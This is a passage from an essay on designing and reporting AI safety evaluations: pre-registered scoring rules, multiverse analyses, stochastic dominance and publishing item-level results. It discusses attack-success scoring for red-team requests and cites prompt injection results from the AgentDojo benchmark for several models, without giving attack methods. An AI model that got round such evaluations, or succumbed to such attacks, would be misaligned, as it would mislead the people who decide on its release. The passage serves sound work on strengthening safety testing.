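No direct evidence yet shows that registration leads to better decisions about AI models, so this part of the case relies on experience in other fields and on arithmetic. In the earlier example, a reader could be 95% confident that a model was safe if it passed under a fixed rule, but only 82% confident if it passed under the best of five rules. If the reader thinks half of all developers register after looking at the results, a registered pass should make them about 88% confident. In that case, registration that nobody can verify loses about half its benefit.

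Keeping to a bad rule can also make a decision worse. For example, a developer might release model B only because it passed on the mean, which was the registered rule. A registered rule should therefore allow the developer to hold back a model that passes.

A plan meant to inform a release should also specify what happens if the model fails. Carro and colleagues explicitly leave deployment decisions out of their protocol, so a developer could follow all six phases, disclose that the model failed the test, and release it anyway.

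### A plan for one evaluation

The plan below is for a hypothetical test of a developer's next chat model. An outside evaluator writes 600 requests, 100 in each of six categories of serious harm, and registers the plan before the developer has a version of the model to test.

| Decision | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 per request, in two batches of 20 |
| Score for each request | Attack success at *k*, with *k* = 10 |
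| Tail level | Worst 5% of each category, which is five requests |
| Weights | One sixth for each category |
| Pass mark | Upper end of the 95% interval below 0.20 |
| Missing replies | Retry once, then exclude; a request with fewer than ten valid replies in either batch scores 1 for that batch |
| Void run | More than 5% of replies missing in any category |
| Number of runs | One, with any earlier or void runs disclosed |
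| After a fail | No release until the model passes a new test on new requests |

The value of *k* assumes that the developer detects and bans an attacker after about one failed attempt in ten, so 1/*d* is ten. The pass mark is also invented, and a real evaluator would have to justify it by the harm a successful request could do.

Evaluators use the first batch of attempts to pick the worst five requests in each category and the second to score them. Using the same batch for both would inflate the tail average, because some requests would be among the worst five only by chance. Many requests may have no harmful replies in the first batch, so the plan should also include a random order for breaking ties.

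If the selected requests each produce a harmful reply 1% of the time, the expected score is about 0.10 and the upper end of its interval is around 0.17, so the model would usually pass. At 3%, the expected score is 0.26 and the model would usually fail.

The rules for missing replies need this much detail because a few blanks can decide a verdict, as they did for GPT-5.2 in *IatroBench* by Gringras. In the plan above, the 5% limit alone would allow 200 missing replies in a category, enough to remove every attempt at the five worst requests. The plan guards against this by scoring a request as 1 when it has too few valid replies. Thomas and colleagues declared a model's results unusable only if more than half were invalid, which would be far too lenient for a safety test.

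The full plan would also include the grader's version and marking scheme, the model settings and the method for calculating the interval. It could also set the wording of the conclusion in advance, as Blandfort and Pawar did when they drafted replacement text for each way their predictions might fail.

The conditions for amendment should become stricter once the run begins. Before the first reply, evaluators can change anything, provided they timestamp the amendment, give a reason and disclose what they already know. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, amended a registration about 15 hours after filing it, before the model intended for release had made any predictions on the test data. An earlier model had already used the same data, and its results had influenced three design choices for the new one. Li disclosed all three, so readers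 know the amendment wasn't completely blind.

After the first reply, the evaluator should change the plan only to fix a fault that someone could recognise without knowing the scores, such as a grader that marks refusals as harmful. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should approve the fix, and the original plan should stay on record. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) has a similar policy. If the researchers find a flaw in a registered criterion after an experiment, they leave the original file unedited as the reference for that experiment.

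The evaluator should mark every reply again with the repaired grader and include both the old and new scores in the final report. If the repair turns a fail into a pass, the model should have to pass again on new requests before release. If the evaluator instead decides that *k* = 10 was too strict, a lower value can apply to the next model.

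## Reporting the result under several rules

An evaluator can report the result under every defensible rule instead of committing to one in advance. In the ten-prompt example, Model B's developer would publish all four scores, two passes and two fails, instead of leaving readers to wonder why it published only the mean. Psychologists developed this approach in the mid-2010s for choices about processing and analysing data.

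### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A multiverse analysis repeats a test on every dataset that researchers could reasonably have built from the same raw data. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen and colleagues (2016) applied this method to a published finding that fertility affects the religiosity of single women and women in relationships differently (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, whether a woman who was dating one partner counted as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues took alternative options from the same researchers' other papers where they could, which gave 120 combinations, and found a significant result in only seven of them.

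In a second study of the same effect, 88 of 210 combinations (42%) were significant. Most of the results lost significance if women who were dating counted as being in a relationship, so the ambiguous questionnaire answer caused much of the disagreement between combinations. A clearer question would have cut the 210 combinations to 70.

Pre-registration wouldn't have revealed this fragility, because a registered plan specifies only one combination. If that had been one of the seven, the finding would have looked sound.

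Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a similar method. Researchers list the justified, valid and non-redundant ways to run an analysis, then plot the results in order of size, usually above a grid showing which choices produced each one. They can also test whether the results as a whole are stronger than chance would produce. Gringras used this method for the 18 and 384 combinations in the scaffolding study.

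### Twenty-nine teams, one dataset

A multiverse contains only the choices that one group of researchers thought of. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) instead recruited 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, and gave them the same data on 2,053 footballers. Each team tested whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams first worked separately, then commented on each other's methods and could revise their own.

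The 29 teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine didn't. The teams used 21 combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work didn't readily explain the differences in their results.

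The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Twenty-two of the 29 estimates lie between 1.10 and 1.48, and the highest has a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66. But on the yes-or-no question, nearly a third of the teams reached a different answer from the rest.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, attribute the variation in results to the research question, which the teams interpreted in different ways. When they reanalysed the data with a precise estimand, the results varied only within a narrow range. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports a similar pattern. AI agents received one team's written method and could depart from it where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the variation came from choices the method had left open.

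This criticism applies even more strongly to aggregation rules, because a mean and a worst-case score are meant to estimate different quantities. Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging the p-values in a multiverse as a rough summary when all the options seem plausible. Averaging model B's mean of 0.04 and its worst-prompt score of 0.40 would give 0.22, which doesn't describe the risk from any kind of user. Evaluators should therefore use a specification curve for choices that are close to arbitrary, such as the exact wording of the grader's instructions, and report the result under each aggregation rule separately, along with the kind of user it represents.

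### Five ways to score the same attacks

In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) did something close to this for AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection attacks on AI agents. They calculated the attack success rate in five ways from the same outcomes. A suite is a group of related tasks, and utility means whether the agent completes the user's task.

| Scoring rule | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
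|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, as published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Pooled over all runs | 1.1% | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Average over common suites | 1.5% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Conditional on utility | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |
| Worst suite | 3.8% | 66.7% | 57.1% |

Claude is the most robust under all five rules, so the choice of rule doesn't affect which of these three models ranks as safest. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini swap places in the last two rows. With a hypothetical pass mark of 25%, Claude passes under every rule, Gemini passes only under the two pooled rules, and GPT-4o-mini passes only when the score is conditional on utility.

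Reporting several rules is more useful when the evaluator separates these questions, as Qin and Tong do. A table that recorded only "ranking not robust" would hide that Claude won every time. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) describes a milder case from a test of following instructions over several turns of conversation. Model rankings stayed fairly stable across aggregation settings, but absolute scores varied substantially.

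### When the choice of rule can't matter

Evaluators can sometimes show that a whole family of rules must agree, without calculating each one. Suppose two models, X and Y, answer the same *n* prompts. Sort each model's harm results from worst to best, so that *x₁* is X's most harmful result and *y₁* is Y's. X has second-order stochastic dominance over Y if, for every *m* from 1 to *n*:

*x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₘ* ≤ *y₁* + *y₂* + … + *yₘ*

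Dividing both sides by *m* turns the sums into tail averages, so the condition means that X's tail average is no worse than Y's at any level, from the single worst prompt (*m* = 1) to the mean (*m* = *n*). X also does at least as well under any rule that averages a penalty for each prompt, as long as the penalty grows at an increasing rate as harm increases. Squaring the results is one such rule. Averaging exponential penalties is another, and it ranks models the same way as log-sum-exp.

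Neither model in the ten-prompt example dominates the other.

| Share of prompts, counted from the worst | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the worst prompt) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100% (the mean) | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Model B is ahead only when the average covers more than 80% of the prompts. An evaluator who wants to focus on the tail would therefore prefer A whether they average over the worst 10% or the worst 50%. For B to dominate A, B's harm rate on the tenth prompt would have to fall from 0.40 to 0.05 or less.

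This guarantee does not cover attack success at *k*. Suppose model C gives a harmful reply 10% of the time on five prompts and never on the other five. Model A dominates C because their means are equal and A's tail average is lower at every smaller share. Yet the chance of harm within ten attempts, averaged over the prompts, is 0.401 for A and 0.326 for C. The first few percentage points of harm probability on a prompt increase this score the most, so spreading the same total risk over more prompts raises it.

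First-order dominance is a stricter condition that also covers attack success at *k*. It requires X's worst result to be no worse than Y's worst, X's second-worst to be no worse than Y's second-worst, and so on. X then does at least as well as Y under every rule that treats all prompts alike and never rewards extra harm. If a rule weights some categories more heavily than others, the evaluator can check for dominance within each category. A model that dominates in every category does at least as well under any category weights.

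Dominance can show whether a new model is at least as safe as the one it replaces, but it only compares them, so both could be too dangerous to release.

### Ranking models by dominance

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) used dominance to rank 12 language models on 5,000 instructions, after merging eight automatic quality measures into one score per reply. Flan-T5 ranked near the bottom under the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, which ignores how bad the worst replies are.

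Strict dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample because it has to hold at every level. Nitsure and colleagues allow "almost" dominance, which they measure with a violation ratio. For the second-order version, they plot each model's running total from the worst result upwards, square the gap between the two lines, and calculate what share of the total squared gap comes from points where the supposedly worse model is ahead. A ratio of 0 means full dominance, and a ratio of 1 means the other model dominates. They tried limits of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4 on this ratio.

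For model A over model B, the ratio is 0.02, so A would almost dominate B under even the strictest of those limits, although B has the lower mean and does far better over ten attempts. Almost dominance is a reasonable way to rank models for someone who cares mainly about the tail, but unlike full dominance, it doesn't guarantee that the choice of rule won't affect the ranking.

Nitsure and colleagues rank many models at once by averaging each model's violation ratios against all the others. This always produces an order, even if no model truly dominates another. Adding another model can change that order, just as it can change the mean win rate.

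They also ranked five models by the toxicity of their text. First-order and second-order dominance gave the same ranking on the full set of prompts. Scoring the prompt together with the model's continuation, instead of the continuation alone, moved Falcon 40b from fourth place to second. The choice of text to score therefore affected the ranking more here than the choice between first-order and second-order dominance.

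*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) extends the test to several measures at once and accounts for how they vary together. An evaluator could use it to compare models on, say, toxicity and accuracy without first combining the two measures into one score.

### The set of rules is also a choice

When no model dominates, the evaluator has to decide which rules to report, and a developer could pad the list with rules that its model passes. In the ten-prompt example, Model B passes under two of the four rules. Its developer could add the median over prompts (zero) and the chance that all ten attempts are harmful (practically zero), then announce a pass under four of six rules, even though the model is no safer.

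Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a dispute of this kind between two teams whose specification curves both looked comprehensive. The first team examined teenagers' well-being and their use of digital technology, and concluded that any association was small. The second team objected to some of the first team's choices, ran its own curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

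Including poor options can also hide a good analysis among bad ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that five choices with two options each give 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better for each choice, only one of the 32 combinations (3%) is fully justified. They criticise the first team in the well-being dispute for including more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires, many of them probably very unreliable.

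Rohrer and colleagues also warn against treating the share of analyses that agree on a conclusion as the probability that it is right. Many of the analyses may repeat nearly the same choice, and some may be worse than others. For the same reasons, "passes under 90% of rules" is a poor headline for a safety test.

It is best to register the set of rules before seeing the scores. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, recommends choosing a small number of plausible alternatives in advance when a language model is the judge. Qin and Tong sort scoring rules into a primary group and a disputed group, so readers can see whether a reversal depends on a rule the reviewers doubted. It does in AgentDojo, where both rules that put GPT-4o-mini ahead of Gemini are disputed. This sorting can decide the conclusion, so evaluators should also do it before they see the scores.

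### From several scores to one decision

A developer either releases a model or doesn't, so someone must turn the table of results into a single verdict. One option is to require a pass under every registered rule. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each rule, its chance of passing all of them is at most 5%, however many rules there are. But safe models are also more likely to fail by chance when they have to pass every rule. With a pass mark of 0.10 for every rule, neither model in the ten-prompt example would pass all four.

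The other option is to use one primary rule to decide whether a model passes, and also report the results under the others. As with a late change of rule, a bad result under a secondary rule could trigger a pause and a new test, but a good one couldn't overturn a failure under the primary rule. This keeps most of the benefit of registration and still shows readers what the primary rule leaves out. It seems the better default, unless a single serious failure under any of the rules would be unacceptable.

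Another objection is that reporting a range of results lets readers choose whichever one they prefer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* gives an extreme example from 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull someone's estimate towards it. Some versions showed a stronger effect than is typical in humans, while others showed no effect or the reverse. A reader could find support for the claim that language models share this human bias, or for the opposite claim.

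Readers will pick favourites among safety scores too. But a developer who publishes only one score has already picked the favourite, and critics can't see the alternatives. If the developer publishes all the scores, a critic can ask why a company whose model will face persistent attackers is quoting the single-attempt mean.

### Publishing the item-level results

If a developer publishes the result of each attempt at each item, readers can apply rules that the developer didn't anticipate. At present, outsiders can rarely redo the calculation. Qin and Tong examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a community collection built on UK AISI's software, and tried to reconstruct earlier published results. They had enough evidence for only 14. For the other 110, the first thing missing was often the link between the evidence and the published claim, the results for the models under comparison, or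 the judge's records. Running the test again wouldn't fill these gaps, because new replies can't show what the original ones contained.

Evaluators also need to repeat the grading. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 prompts, then ran the same judge again with unchanged instructions and its randomness setting at zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. An outsider who calculated a worst-case score from one set of grades would partly be measuring the judge's inconsistency. Yorke published the raw judge outputs from every run, so readers can separate that inconsistency from the models' performance.

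Evaluators cannot always publish everything from a safety test, because a model's replies may include working instructions for a weapon and developers can train on prompts once they are public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists should be able to form their own views instead of relying on an evaluator's judgement, but accepts that commercial redactions and limited staff time rule out perfect transparency. METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, described its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

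Readers can apply aggregation rules without the text, however. For each attempt, the developer could publish a random item code, a category and a mark, with blanks for missing replies. The hypothetical plan with 600 requests and 40 attempts at each would produce 24,000 short rows. Anyone could use them to calculate the mean, a tail average or attack success at ten attempts, and check whether one model dominates another. If the category names would point attackers to a weakness, the developer could replace them with codes until it fixed the weakness.

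*Evaluation Cards* links each aggregate to the records behind it and shows undisclosed fields as gaps. Under this convention, a developer that withheld one category couldn't quietly drop it from the average. Readers would still have to trust the marks, unless an outside reviewer with access to the replies checked a sample.
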